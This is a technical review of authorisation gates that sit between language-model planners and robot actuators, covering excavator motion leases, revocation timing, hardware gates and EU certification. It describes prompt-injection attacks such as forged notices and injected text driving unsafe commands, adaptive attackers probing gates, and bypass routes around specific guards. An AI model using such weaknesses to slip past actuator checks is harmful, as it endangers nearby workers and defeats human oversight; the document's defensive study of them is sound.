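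These levels only partly answer the objection. They keep routine work quick and make dangerous work harder to authorise, but a person must still approve even trivial changes outside the mission. Suppose a hospital's robots make 600 deliveries a day and 5% of them need such a change. If staff take four minutes to answer each of the 30 requests, the robots wait a combined two hours a day. A four-minute delay matters little for most packages, but it may be too long for an urgent drug, and the operator would do better to sign an alternative destination at the start.

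People who answer 30 requests a day may also begin to approve them without looking. A forged notice would then succeed if it led the robot to make a plausible request. Displaying the provenance labels on the approval screen could help. A label such as "new destination, source: text on a sign" would give a tired nurse a reason to telephone Station 101 before approving. A judging model like the one Chang and colleagues built could also flag suspicious requests, without having the power to approve any.

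Forged notices can still cause delay. A false warning may cause the planner to wait, and AuthGuard-R cannot make the planner propose a movement. Chepuri and Srivastava count repeated false alarms as an attack, but their proofs do not cover availability. They suggest authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help, which would at least let a robot report that it is stuck in front of a forged notice.

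## Withdrawing permission from an excavator in motion

An excavator with a full bucket can take more than ten seconds to swing round and start dumping. If the foreman closes the dump site during that time because somebody has to work there, the permission that the gate checked at the start is no longer valid.

In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Shahna, Park and colleagues propose "execution-bound authorization", which ties each permission to one exact movement and keeps checking the permission until the movement ends. They tested it on a simulated 30-tonne excavator that gets its plans from a language model. The model can only propose actions, as in Chepuri and Srivastava's AuthGuard-R, which checks each action against a signed mission. The operator's mission contract lists the permitted dump sites and types of movement, and sets numerical limits.

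### A lease for one movement

The language model proposes an action, such as dumping at site A at a certain speed. A separate program turns this into a motion, specifying the angles of the swing, boom, arm and bucket at every moment. Another program checks that the motion is within the limits of the joints, hydraulic cylinders and oil flow. If it is, and the mission permits the action, the gate issues a lease, which is a single-use permission with an expiry time.

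The gate protects the lease with a message authentication code, as SecOC does for messages in cars. The code covers everything in the lease:

| Covered by the lease | Problem that the gate can detect |
|---|---|
| Action | Someone has changed the destination or the speed |
| Exact motion | Someone has substituted a different path |
| Mission contract | The operator has amended the mission since approval |
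| Starting state and tolerance | The arm has moved away from where the motion begins |
| Issue and expiry times | The approval is too old |
| Random number and request number | Someone is presenting a used lease again |

Tying the lease to an exact motion matters when a mission permits more than one destination. Suppose the mission allows dumping at site A and at pad B, 25° to one side, and the operator has approved site A for this load. An attacker then presents the pad B motion under the approval for site A. A gate that only compares the motion with the mission would allow it, as the simpler gates did in the simulations. The lease-based gate rejected the motion because it did not match the lease, and then carried out the approved dump.

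### Checking again at dispatch

In the simulated digging, about a second passed between approval and dispatch, the moment when the gate sends the motion to the hydraulic controller. At dispatch the gate goes through these steps:

1. It verifies the lease's code, expiry time and single use, and confirms that it has sole control of the channel to the hydraulics.
2. It compares the action, the motion, the recorded starting state and the current mission with the lease.
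3. It checks again that the permission is still in force and covers the action.
4. It measures the joints and confirms that they are close enough to the start of the motion.
5. It marks the lease as used, logs the dispatch and sends the motion.

The gate locks its own records and the list of revocations throughout these steps, so no revocation can take effect between step 3 and the dispatch of the motion in step 5. A revocation that arrives during that interval waits until the dispatch is complete, and the checks during the movement then detect it.

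Step 4 needs a tolerance because a loaded arm never stays perfectly still. Shahna and colleagues calculate it from how close the motion comes to the machine's mechanical limits:

*ρ* = smallest margin − *v*Δ*t*/2

The smallest margin is the least distance, expressed as an angle, between any joint or cylinder and its limit at the sampled points of the motion. The second term allows for movement between samples, where *v* is the highest joint speed and Δ*t* is the time between samples. If the smallest margin is 0.14 rad, the highest joint speed is 0.6 rad/s and the samples are 0.1 s apart, then *ρ* = 0.14 − 0.03 = 0.11 rad. The motions in the study had tolerances of 0.096 to 0.115 rad, or about 5.5° to 6.6°.

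A tolerance of 0.1 rad is generous for a machine this size. If the bucket is 8 m from the swing axis, 0.1 rad of swing moves it 80 cm. The tolerance keeps the excavator away from its mechanical limits but doesn't account for the site's boundaries or where people stand, so a narrow site would need a tighter one.

### Attacks between approval and dispatch

Shahna and colleagues tested the gate's decisions on 552 attacks and 120 legitimate cases, without moving the simulated arm. The full gate allowed no unauthorised dispatch and admitted all 120 legitimate cases. They ran the same attacks against weaker gates:

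| Gate | Unauthorised dispatches in 552 attacks |
|---|---|
| No checks | 504 |
| Physical limits only | 504 |
| Mission limits, with or without physical limits | 240 |
| Full check at approval, but only the token at dispatch | 120 |
| Full check at approval and dispatch | 0 |

The remaining 48 attacks could not produce an unauthorised dispatch under any gate. Some aimed at a hazardous target that the operator had authorised, and the others were attempts to write directly to the actuators, which the set-up ruled out. The physical check stopped none of the other 504 attacks, because the excavator could perform every motion involved.

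The gate that rechecked only the token confirmed that the lease was genuine, unexpired and unused. In all 120 of its failures, something had changed after approval, such as a revocation, a substituted target or a different machine state. A valid token shows only that the gate once approved something, so this check would miss a foreman's decision to close the site half a second earlier.

Requiring exactly the same state at dispatch also blocked every attack, but it refused 24 legitimate cases in which the tool had drifted by 4 mm, within the fixed tolerance of 10 mm at the tool's tip used in these tests. The researchers designed those cases as one of five groups, so the 20% refusal rate is a poor guide to real work. The digging simulations are better evidence, because all 52 delayed dispatches involved some drift, at most 0.0033 rad, and a gate that required an exact match would have refused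 every one.

The 552 attacks also came from only 23 types, with 24 variations of each, so zero successes is weaker evidence than the number of attacks suggests. Shahna and colleagues therefore added attackers that saw the gate's decisions and reasons and used them to adjust their next attempt. None of their 5,120 attempts against the full gate succeeded, but they got past every other gate except the one that required an exact match.

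A plain check of mission and physical limits can stop a misled planner without a lease. In tests with two small language models and 30 manipulated prompts for each combination of model and instructions, an unchecked excavator carried out 29 or 30 unauthorised commands per combination. The plain check stopped all of them, as did the full gate. But the plain check let through all 32 attacks that stayed within the mission and used an outdated or substituted approval. The full gate blocked these attacks because it also checks the lease.

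### Where the last check has to run

Locking the revocation list works only if the gate can access it directly. On a building site, the foreman may close a dump site in an office system while the excavator holds a copy of the list that updates later.

D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues studied the same gap in factories in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). In their example, a language model takes about a second to decide to restart a conveyor, and the command may then wait for somebody to confirm it. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The line's controller has the true state, and the gate reads a copy of it.

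When the gate checked a copy, it missed some pauses. Depending on the set-up, a pause entered from a few milliseconds to more than 100 ms after the command did not stop the conveyor from restarting. A faster gate shortens this interval but cannot eliminate it. Only a check inside the controller, made in the same cycle that starts the conveyor, eliminated it.

The simplest such check is an interlock, which blocks the restart if the line is paused when the command arrives. The alternative is to attach to the command the version number of the state it was based on, and block it if the state has changed since. Suppose the line is at version 7 when the planner decides to restart it. The operator pauses the line (version 8), clears the jam and resumes it (version 9), and then the restart command arrives. The interlock allows the command because the line is running, but the version check blocks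 it because the planner's decision was made before the pause.

Version numbers can also cause many false denials if they cover too much. If relevant and irrelevant changes all raise the number, arriving at random at a rate *λ*, and the gate takes a time Δ between its two readings, it refuses a valid command with probability

1 − e<sup>−*λ*Δ</sup>

If sensors update 20 times a second and the gate takes 50 ms, the chance that an update arrives during the check is 63%. If only changes to the line's own state count, and these happen once a minute, the chance is less than 0.1%. In D'Agati and colleagues' experiments, using a single version number for the whole factory cell caused the gate to refuse up to 100% of valid commands.

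The excavator's gate has this weakness too. It compares the whole mission contract with the one in the lease, both at dispatch and during the movement. As specified, it would stop a loaded excavator in mid-swing because of an unrelated amendment, such as opening a second dump site.

The factory experiments also suggest that the foreman should wait for the excavator to confirm a closure before sending anyone in. A controller can eliminate the gap only for state that it owns, so a closure entered in the office does not protect anyone until it reaches the excavator.

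### Commands that arrive late

Language models make late commands common. In *NAVGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a language model plans a robot's route and takes 3 to 19 seconds over each decision, while a smaller model steers and updates the path every 0.5 to 1 second. If an obstacle appears while the planner is working, the robot may receive a command to walk on long after it has stopped.

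Only one operation at a time has permission to move the robot, and each permission has a version number. Suppose the planner starts work under version 41. When a laser sensor detects an obstacle, the system immediately revokes the permission and raises the version number to 42. Ten seconds later the planner's command arrives, still marked 41, and a final filter on the robot drops it. The old command stays invalid even after the alarm is cleared, and the robot needs fresh sensor readings and a new permission before it can move.

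Zhou and colleagues tested this on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, with 30 trials per set-up in each scenario. They compared revoking permission immediately with waiting for the next regular control step, and planning while the robot moves with planning and moving in turn:

| Set-up | Missed stops | Time to halt, 95th percentile | Trials in which an outdated command got through |
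|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with tools only | 9 of 30 | 2,150 ms | 11 of 30 |
| In turn, waits for next step | 7 of 30 | 1,840 ms | 8 of 30 |
| In turn, revokes immediately | 2 of 30 | 420 ms | 3 of 30 |
| Overlapping, waits for next step | 5 of 30 | 1,310 ms | 6 of 30 |
| Overlapping, revokes immediately | 0 of 30 | 180 ms | 1 of 30 |

A robot moving at 1 m/s travels at most 18 cm in 180 ms, compared with up to 2.15 m in 2,150 ms. Immediate revocation accounts for most of the improvement.

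The version rule should reject every outdated command, so the one that got through suggests the filter did not always apply the rule as written. With only 30 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 17%. The version numbers also protect only against late commands. A hostile program that could read the current number and write to the filter could presumably attach it to its own command.

### Closing the site in mid-swing

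A robot dog can stand still when its permission ends, but an excavator swinging more than a tonne of soil in its bucket takes seconds to stop, and how it stops affects where the soil lands.

Every 10 ms, Shahna and colleagues' gate checks whether the permission has expired, whether anyone has revoked it or changed the mission, and whether any joint has strayed from the planned motion by more than the tolerance. If any of these has happened, the gate cancels the movement and computes a stop.

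In the simulations, the dump site closed at ten different times, from 0.8 to 17.3 seconds after dispatch, in four kinds of soil and digging conditions. Dumping began after 11.3 seconds. A gate that checked only at dispatch let up to 1.23 m³ of soil land on the closed site. With checks during the movement, no soil landed there if the site closed before dumping began. If it closed during dumping, up to 0.33 m³ landed, which is roughly 450 kg and enough to kill someone underneath.

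Some of that soil was already in the air when the stop began, so no gate could have held it back. When the gate simply froze the arm, up to 0.24 m³ landed on the closed site, but at most 0.02 m³ left the bucket during the stop.

### Freezing the arm or planning a stop

Freezing means that the controller holds the arm's target at its current position. The target goes from full speed to zero instantly, which is faster than the machine can follow, so the upper body swings past the target and the motor drags it back.

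The planned stop starts with the arm's current position, speed and acceleration and brings all the joints smoothly to rest. The gate tries durations from 0.5 to 8 seconds in steps of 0.05 and takes the shortest that respects the limits on the joints, cylinders, oil flow and acceleration. For a joint moving at a steady speed *v*, a stop of duration *T* covers a distance of *vT*/2, and the deceleration peaks at 1.5*v*/*T*. If the excavator is swinging at 0.4 rad/s and the limit is 0.3 rad/s², the stop has to last

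*T* = 1.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 2 s

and the arm swings another 0.4 rad, or 23°, before it comes to rest. The plan also curls the bucket back so that its opening faces upwards and it keeps more of its load.

The soil figures in the table are the maximum on the closed site when the closure came during dumping. The other figures are the worst results when it came during the swing:

| Response | Soil on closed site | Peak motor torque, share of nominal limit | Back-swing | Time to settle |
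|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks after dispatch | 1.23 m³ | – | – | – |
| Freeze the arm | 0.24 m³ | 102% | 24.9° | 6.3 s |
| Planned stop without curling | 0.51 m³ | – | – | – |
| Planned stop with curling | 0.33 m³ | 74% | 0.05° | 2.1 s |

When the bucket is 8 m from the axis, a back-swing of 24.9° moves it about 3.5 m in a direction that nobody nearby would expect from a stopping machine. The back-swing also keeps the swing motor at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds. The planned stop is clearly better during the swing.

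During dumping, freezing spilled less than the planned stop because the bucket stops tipping almost immediately. In the planned stop, the bucket keeps tipping briefly as it slows down, then curls back. Shahna and colleagues report this as a trade-off. The best gate might freeze the bucket if the excavator has already stopped swinging and use the planned stop otherwise, but they did not test that combination.

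The arm can also move a long way during a planned stop. The longest stop in the simulations covered 33°, or about 4.6 m at that reach. The checks on the planned stop cover the machine's limits but not people or obstacles in the way. If the foreman revokes permission because someone has walked into the arm's path, the arm may hit that person during a smooth stop. This case calls for an emergency stop, despite the strain on the machine.

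### The missing 142 milliseconds

Computing a stop took a median of 142 ms, during which the simulation paused the excavator. A real excavator would keep moving. At 0.4 rad/s, it would swing another 3.3° and move the bucket about 45 cm, and a bucket already tipping would keep emptying. The stop would also start from the wrong position unless the program predicted where the arm would be when the computation finished. The figures for spilled soil and back-swing therefore apply to a machine that can react faster than the tested software.

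The delay looks fixable. The program was written in Python, and a compiled version would probably be much faster. The gate could also compute stops ahead of time, like the driverless cars that always keep a verified plan for reaching the hard shoulder. Even at 142 ms per stop, it could prepare about seven a second.

The guarantee also depends on the search finding a stop. It found one in all 56 runs that used a planned stop, but the method does not ensure that an acceptable stop exists in every position, so an excavator would need a fallback.

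Shahna and colleagues also assume that only the gate can send commands to the actuators. On a real excavator whose hydraulic valves take commands from a CAN bus, any other unit on that bus might be able to move the arm without a lease. They count the motion generator, physical checks, sensors, clock and controller as part of the trusted base. They have not tested the gate on a real excavator.

### Approved exit states

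After a foreman revokes permission, a moving excavator still has to slow its swing and curl its bucket. These movements need approval in advance, as a driverless car's fallback manoeuvre does, so engineers have to decide what a machine may do after losing permission and what state it should end up in.

In *Physical AI Safety*, an article in a trade magazine for factory engineers, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) calls these conditions approved exit states. A machine cannot always abandon a physical action halfway without creating a new risk. A lost permission differs from a fault or a hazard because the machine may be working perfectly with nobody in danger, so there is often time for an orderly exit. Many factories already have part of what they need, such as valves with a set position for signal failure, but Gill-Lakhowal advises checking whether these arrangements cover a withdrawn permission.

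How a machine should respond when permission is withdrawn depends on the machine and what it is doing at the time. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a remotely operated robot with a boundary around objects it must not touch. If the operator keeps pushing the tool inwards at the boundary, the robot takes over, returns the arm to its starting pose and stays paused until the operator authorises it again. It also discards the operator's last target so that the arm does not head back to the boundary when work resumes.

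Eide and Holt (2026) argue in *ARC-2* that withdrawing a robot's authority and stopping it are separate decisions. Their example is a robot lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair, where returning to the starting pose partway through would be unsafe. Instead, the robot would switch to a restricted fallback mode, slow down, and continue only until the patient is in a supported position. It would then ask a qualified person to take over, and make a controlled stop if nobody did so in time. An immediate power cut would remain available for collisions and excessive force. Eide and Holt have not tested the sequence or specified how long each step may take.

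If a machine may finish part of its task and the planner can decide what counts as a supported position, a misled planner can keep the machine working long after its permission has ended. The exit procedure therefore has to be fixed in advance, and a controller other than the planner should carry it out. Eide and Holt also warn that false monitoring signals can force dangerous stops.

An exit state may also be safe only for a while. Shahna and colleagues' excavator stops and holds its loaded bucket in the air with the power on, which would be a category 2 stop under IEC 60204-1. In the simulations, the site reopened 26 seconds after dispatch, and the excavator received a new lease and finished the job in all 96 runs with supervision. If the site stayed closed for hours, someone would have to authorise another place to put the soil down.

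Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing exits by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the machine's behaviour with the approved plan. If the exit goes wrong during only half a second of a 17-second movement, one random test has about a 3% chance of finding the problem, and it takes about 100 tests to reach a 95% chance. Testing at ten fixed closure times, as in the excavator study, could easily miss it.

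## Proposals for a separate hardware gate

The excavator's gate works only if nothing else can send commands to the hydraulics, and a program that shares a computer with the planner can't guarantee that. Several recent proposals would therefore put the last check in a separate device next to the actuator, as openpilot does in cars with a microcontroller.

*Compute Regeneration through Re-Productization* (2026) describes a service robot whose main computer limits how far one command can turn a motor. But the motor's firmware accepts any 16-bit number of pulses, so malware that can write to the motor's cable can request up to 65,535. The messages also carry no checksum, so the motor can't detect a corrupted number. The paper recommends moving the limit into the firmware.

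### Sentinel's limits on the wire

*Sentinel*, a Manifund fundraising page by the engineer Keith Gariepy, describes a small microcontroller board on the cable between a robot's computer and an actuator. The board checks each command against caps on speed, acceleration, effort (force or torque) and position. If a command exceeds a cap, the board reduces it to the cap, passes it on and logs the original and reduced values.

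Gariepy chose to reduce commands because needless stops would tempt people to bypass the board. But reducing a command can take the arm off the route that the planner checked for obstacles. Suppose the planner tells one joint to turn 90° and another 45° within a second, and the cap is 60° per second. After one second, the second joint has arrived but the first is still 30° short.

The speed cap is set in ticks per second, where a tick is the smallest step the actuator counts. If a joint has 4,096 ticks per turn, a cap of 1,024 allows a quarter turn per second. At that speed, the tip of a 20 cm arm moves at 0.31 m/s and the tip of an 80 cm arm at 1.26 m/s. Whoever sets the cap therefore needs information about the arm, although the board can enforce the cap without it.

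So far Gariepy has demonstrated a bench prototype with one actuator, which moves freely between 10° and 170°. The board rewrites any request outside that range. The fundraiser gives no results for speed, acceleration or effort, and no latency figures. Gariepy states that the board is not certified and does not by itself make a robot safe around people.

### Tests that others can rerun

In *Making actuator-boundary safety claims reproducible (SSC + conformance proposal)*, Gariepy says the hardware is not especially novel and puts more weight on the testing scheme. The Sentinel Safety Contract (SSC) is a machine-readable specification of the caps, operating modes and stopping behaviour. A test suite sends the board forbidden, garbled and random commands. The results go into an "evidence pack" with the configuration, firmware version, number of trials, number of times the board locked up and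 spread of its response times. Another laboratory could repeat the tests and compare results.

That would be an improvement on demonstration videos. Each log entry will contain a hash of the one before, as in the flight logs of Indian drones. But the log will record the command that the board passed on, which may differ from what the motor did. Gariepy plans to later add an external sensor to measure the actual movement, along with tests of tampering and bypasses.

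Gariepy's *Proposal*, a post on the Open Robotics forum, received one substantive reply. The commenter asked above all for tests of whether commands could bypass the gate, having mostly seen failures through "a second door, not a weak door". The commenter also asked for tests with the checking process killed, tests at 200 commands a second as well as 10, and the rate of violations when nobody is attacking the system.

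### An Internet-Draft without hardware

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and a draft expires after at most six months. Das (2026), in *Computation Is Not Authority*, proposes "hardware-enforced" control over the actions of AI systems. It is a single inventor's submission with related patents pending, and not an adopted standard. A companion draft, Das (2026), in *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation*, applies the idea to industrial plants and robots:

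1. An AI agent proposes setting a pressure controller to 8.0 bar. Nothing happens yet.
2. A protected checker compares the proposal with the permitted values, the controller's operating mode, its interlocks and any permit to work. If everything matches, it issues a single-use permission that lasts five seconds.
3. The permission travels with the command to the last component that can still refuse it.
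4. That component compares the live command with the permission, marks the permission as used and drives the output.

Step 4 blocks the command if it arrives as 18.0 bar, or if a technician has switched the controller to local operation in the meantime. The permission works much like the excavator's lease. The sender has to prove that it holds a separate secret key, so a stolen copy of the permission is not enough.

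Das has published a working version in Python, which passed all 58 of its tests. The complete check took a median of 0.39 milliseconds, and 99% of checks took no more than 0.62 milliseconds. But the main tests concern a $50 refund, and only one of eight variations involves an industrial controller. Das states that the code is not a hardware security boundary and that the timings do not show how fast one would be. In the plant version, software makes the final check, possibly in a gateway in front of the controller.

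Das also points out that the program can crash after marking a permission as used but before the action is complete. Somebody can check the account to see whether a refund went through, but if a robot was told to advance 10 cm, somebody has to measure where it is before sending the command again, or it may advance 20 cm in total.

### HDP-P runs in software

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes signed tokens that show which person authorised an AI agent's actions and through which chain of agents. HDP-P extends this to robots. Both come from Helixar, a New Zealand company.

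Helixar Labs' *HDP-P* (2026) places the check in the software that coordinates the robot's tasks, not in dedicated hardware. That software works on a scale of 10 to 100 milliseconds, and the check must stay out of the control loop that updates the motors a thousand times a second. The specification recommends a security chip only for proving which robot the token belongs to. Compromised software between the check and the motors can therefore still change a command.

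A token lists permitted actions, forbidden zones, force and speed limits, and the highest permitted class of irreversibility. Reading a sensor is class 0 and moving an object is class 1. Cutting material is class 2 and needs confirmation from one person. A surgical incision is class 3 and needs confirmation from two people.

In Helixar's *HDP-P Physical Safety Demo*, Google's Gemma language model plans the movements of a simulated arm limited to 35 newtons and 0.4 m/s. Injected text makes the model output a command for 50 newtons at 2 m/s in an area where people work, and a guard blocks it.

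The Python package page for *HDP-P* claims that the signature check catches an unsigned command from a misled model. In the demonstration, however, the injected command passes that check because the signature covers the token, not the command. It fails the next check. An injected command to gently pick up the wrong box would apparently pass all six checks.

Another weakness in the package's code example is that the guard relies on the calling program to declare how much force and speed the action will use. If that program declares 5 newtons and then sends a command for 50, the guard has approved the wrong force. The malware on the Raven II exploited a similar gap between the check and the command.

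Dalugoda reports that HDP-P blocked unauthorised class 3 actions in under 100 milliseconds when measured in a simulated environment. Helixar Labs also describes an attack on a surgical robot that ends with "Patient protected", but says in a disclaimer that such scenarios are hypothetical.

### When the gate loses power

Sentinel's standard stop holds the actuator in position with limited force, which takes power. Gariepy says switching off is not always safe, because a loaded arm may fall. The fundraiser does not specify what happens if the board's own power supply fails. Commands would presumably stop arriving, and the result would depend on the motor. Many digital servos hold their last position, while analogue ones usually go slack.

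Das requires the gate to refuse a command whenever it cannot verify permission. In a plant, a refusal leaves the machine running as before, because the controller's inner loop does not pass through the gate. A heater would keep tracking its last approved temperature, and a failed gate would block the command to lower it, so the plant's separate safety system would have to intervene.

HDP-P requires a safe stop when authorisation times out. A guard without power can't send the stop command, so the robot's controller has to detect that the guard's signals have stopped. On power cuts, Helixar's *When AI Agents Control Physical Systems* (2026) states only that the record of attempted commands survives.

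Balancing robots are even harder to stop with a separate gate. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that an ordinary robot cell can cut the power, whereas a humanoid needs its balancing software to reach a standstill. A separate gate on a humanoid would therefore depend on some of the software it is supposed to guard against.

### Caps and purposes

A gate needs very different information depending on what it checks:

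| Question | Information the gate needs |
|---|---|
| Is the requested angle between 10° and 170°? | The command |
| Is the joint turning too fast? | The command, the previous command and a clock |
| Will the tool stay out of the area where people work? | All joint angles, the arm's dimensions and the area's boundaries |
| Did the operator approve this pressure on this valve? | A signed permission and up-to-date revocations |
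| Is this the package the operator meant? | Reliable recognition of the package |

A board on the motor cable can answer the first two questions by itself, but it needs information from elsewhere to answer the others. If that information comes from the computer the board is meant to guard against, an attacker can falsify it and the board will approve a harmful command. The board could have its own sensors and map, but then it would no longer be a small device.

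A cap also acts late. In *Where does an intent-validation layer sit relative to Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard*, the developer of a robot planning language notes that a cap at the device stops a bad plan only when the robot reaches the bad action, whereas a check of the whole plan rejects it before the robot starts. If a robot is told to stack five boxes and the fifth would be out of reach, the cap leaves an unfinished stack of four.

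A forum commenter reported that rewording an instruction pushed a robot's control model outside its safe limits in 44 of 50 matched pairs, although the wording never looked unsafe. Checking the user's words is therefore no substitute for checking the robot's actions. The comment was a reply to *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, in which Julio presented xZane, a program that checks each proposed action against the device's declared capabilities. A separate layer reacts to sensor readings, and the device's own safety function runs underneath. Julio has run xZane on a wheeled robot, a television and a robot vacuum, but offered to discuss its rejection figures only privately.

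### Verifying a small device

A position cap needs only a very small program. If commands are 16-bit numbers, a tester sending 1,000 a second can try all 65,536 in about a minute. A speed cap also depends on the previous command, so there are 4.3 billion pairs to test, which would take about 50 days. An acceleration cap depends on three commands in a row, and testing every combination would take almost 9,000 years. Engineers can instead run the same code on a faster computer or prove the arithmetic correct, which is feasible for a few lines of code.

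Some other part of the gate is probably weaker than the arithmetic. Gariepy lists a lock-up caused by garbled messages as one of the project's two main risks. If 10,000 random messages cause no lock-up, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, and an attacker doesn't choose messages at random. Das's gate has more things that can fail, including signatures, a clock, revocations and a record of used permissions that has to survive a restart.

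Even a flawless board can check only the commands that pass through it. Feng and colleagues describe devices that attackers can attach to a servomotor's communication line to alter the commands it carries. Someone with access to the robot could fit one between Sentinel and the motor and override the caps.

A cap doesn't need keys to check a command, but somebody has to be able to change its limits. Gariepy plans to control this with a physical switch or jumper, so anyone who can open the case may be able to change them. Das leaves it to whoever builds a production system to issue, replace and revoke keys. In most of the tests, the checker and the final gate share a secret key, which has the same weakness as shared keys in cars. A tested variant uses digital signatures instead.

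The second route to the motor is the hardest to rule out, because whether it exists depends on the whole installation. In Das's example, an agent's commands go through the gate, but the controller also accepts raw commands over Modbus, an old industrial protocol. Anyone who can reach that connection can bypass the gate. A device that also controls the motor's power is less exposed to this problem. *Jiao* (2026) describes a safety unit on a dedicated partition that can override motor enable signals, brakes and emergency-stop circuits in hardware. It could halt a motor that received its command by another path, though only after detecting the problem. The main published measurement is an 84.5% reduction in timing irregularity, which does not show how well the unit resists attack.

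### What existing controllers already do

Many robots use ROS 2, an open-source middleware, with controllers from the ros2_control project. In the forum thread *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi*, a developer proposed a guard against commands that arrive late over a wireless link. A ros2_control developer replied that the project's controllers for wheeled robots already drop outdated velocity commands, set the output to zero when no fresh command arrives, and have acceleration limits. Another user warned that an instant stop is unsafe for many robots. The first developer accepted these points, later concluded that the community didn't need another controller overriding commands, and turned the guard into a passive monitor.

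Commercial software has similar protections. PickNik says its robot-arm controllers check every control cycle and either reduce a command or bring the arm to a controlled stop. DIRA's *Shaping the future of safe robotic motion* advertises motor drives from Synapticon that go further by monitoring speed and position close to the actuator. The builder of Sigyn, a hobby robot, reports in *Finally, a report on Sigyn's safety system* that separate microcontroller boards already manage almost all of its safety functions.

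Sentinel's separation from the main computer is more useful than its limits, which are not new. ros2_control lets installers switch off joint limits for the whole robot or a single joint, and an attacker who controls the main computer could presumably do the same. Bednarczyk and Doisy (2026) told a ROS conference in Paris that an emergency stop triggered by ROS 2 does not count as a safety function under IEC 61508 or ISO 13849. Another set of limits could help a lot on a cheap research arm whose servos execute any command, but would add little to a factory robot with safety-rated drives.

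Existing controllers do less to check permission. Just before a command goes out, the open-source program RLSOK checks whether the robot's software is still approved and its controller configuration is unchanged. In *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, its developer describes a test in which the result changed from "would allow" to "would block" after someone swapped the controller on five simulated joints. The program sent no commands in that test, so it has not yet been shown to stop one. One forum member replied that they had no idea what the software did.

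Practitioners also worry that operators will switch gates off. In *Exploring Runtime Trust and Authorization Patterns for ROS2-Based Autonomous Systems*, a discussion started by Tushar, one contributor warned that teams bypass permission systems that take effort to use. Another said operators typically discover false denials during a demonstration and then disable the gate. That contributor's own safety check had fired in 5 of 100 harmless episodes. All five came from two of the ten tasks, which suggested that the limit was in the wrong place. Testing only with attacks would not have revealed this.

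## Certifying a gate under machine and vehicle safety rules

A gate that works on a test bench still has to pass a safety assessment before a manufacturer can rely on it to protect people. For factory robots and excavators sold in the European Union, the main law will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Cars and aircraft fall under other laws.

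### What the Machinery Regulation requires of a gate

The regulation requires a machine's control system to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard, as well as hardware faults, logic errors and operators' mistakes. People will argue about what is foreseeable, but since the TRITON attack a manufacturer could hardly claim that nobody would tamper with a safety controller. Forged notices like those that misled GPT-4o are arguably foreseeable too, if following one could lead a robot to hurt someone.

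A section on protection against corruption also requires that connecting another device not create a hazard. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes. The machine must also record any intervention in that software, legitimate or not. The switch or jumper that controls changes to Sentinel's caps would probably need a lock and a record of each change.

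Other requirements restrict how a gate may refuse commands. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command, so a gate that blocked stop commands that lacked a valid signature could break the law. A power cut or lost network connection must not create a hazard, and the machine must not drop anything it is holding. A gate that needs a remote server to confirm permissions therefore has to leave the machine in a safe state when the server is unreachable.

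The manufacturer sets the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither an operator nor a machine that learns may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. A signed mission can therefore add restrictions within the safety limits but cannot relax them. If the assessed limit near people is 1 m/s, the gate has to reject a command to move at 2 m/s there, even if the signature is genuine.

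### Outside assessment and machine learning

Who has to assess a gate depends on what it does and whether it learns. A notified body is an outside organisation that a government has designated to assess products. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a manufacturer can follow to gain a presumption that its product complies.

| Gate | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary logic for a safety function, sold as a separate component | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
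| Machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function | Always a notified body |
| A check that performs no safety function | Usually the manufacturer, as part of the whole machine |

A robot maker still needs a notified body if it builds a learning gate into its own robots, because the law also lists embedded systems of this kind. The planner, even if it is a large language model, doesn't need one if safety doesn't depend on it. Manufacturers therefore have both a legal and an engineering reason to put the protection into a simple gate.

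The regulation's definitions don't cover "self-evolving". A person detector that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but most neural networks stop learning before installation. If a network that has stopped learning doesn't qualify, a person detector sold separately would still be on the list of products that need assessment by a notified body unless they follow harmonised standards. No harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, so such a detector would probably need outside assessment either way.

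Until this summer, a learning gate was also subject to the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of this overlap. The Commission must instead add the AI Act's requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and the additions should apply by 2 August 2028. They include rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

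Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the change concerning because AI increasingly performs functions that mechanical safeguards once performed. The date does not reduce workers' protection, because the AI Act's high-risk rules for such products start on the same date. The text the Commission adopts will determine whether protection becomes weaker. From January 2027 a notified body will have to assess safety components that learn, at first without the AI-specific requirements.

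### Defining the function and setting its level

Suppose a robot arm with an AI planner fills orders from shelves that a worker restocks. A certifier would first want a testable definition of what the gate must do, such as "when the laser scanner detects a person in the marked area, the gate blocks all movement commands and the arm is at rest within 0.5 seconds". A definition such as "prevents dangerous movements" is too vague to test.

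ISO 13849-1, the machinery standard behind the performance levels, then derives the required level from three questions. Engineers answer them as if the gate did not exist. For serious injuries the results are:

| Exposure to the hazard | Can the person avoid harm? | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent or long | Hardly ever | e |
| Frequent or long | Under some conditions | d |
| Rare and short | Hardly ever | d |
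| Rare and short | Under some conditions | c |

A heavy robot arm could fracture the skull of a worker who is beside it every day. The gate needs performance level d if the arm is slow enough to dodge, and otherwise level e, which requires a dangerous failure rate ten times lower.

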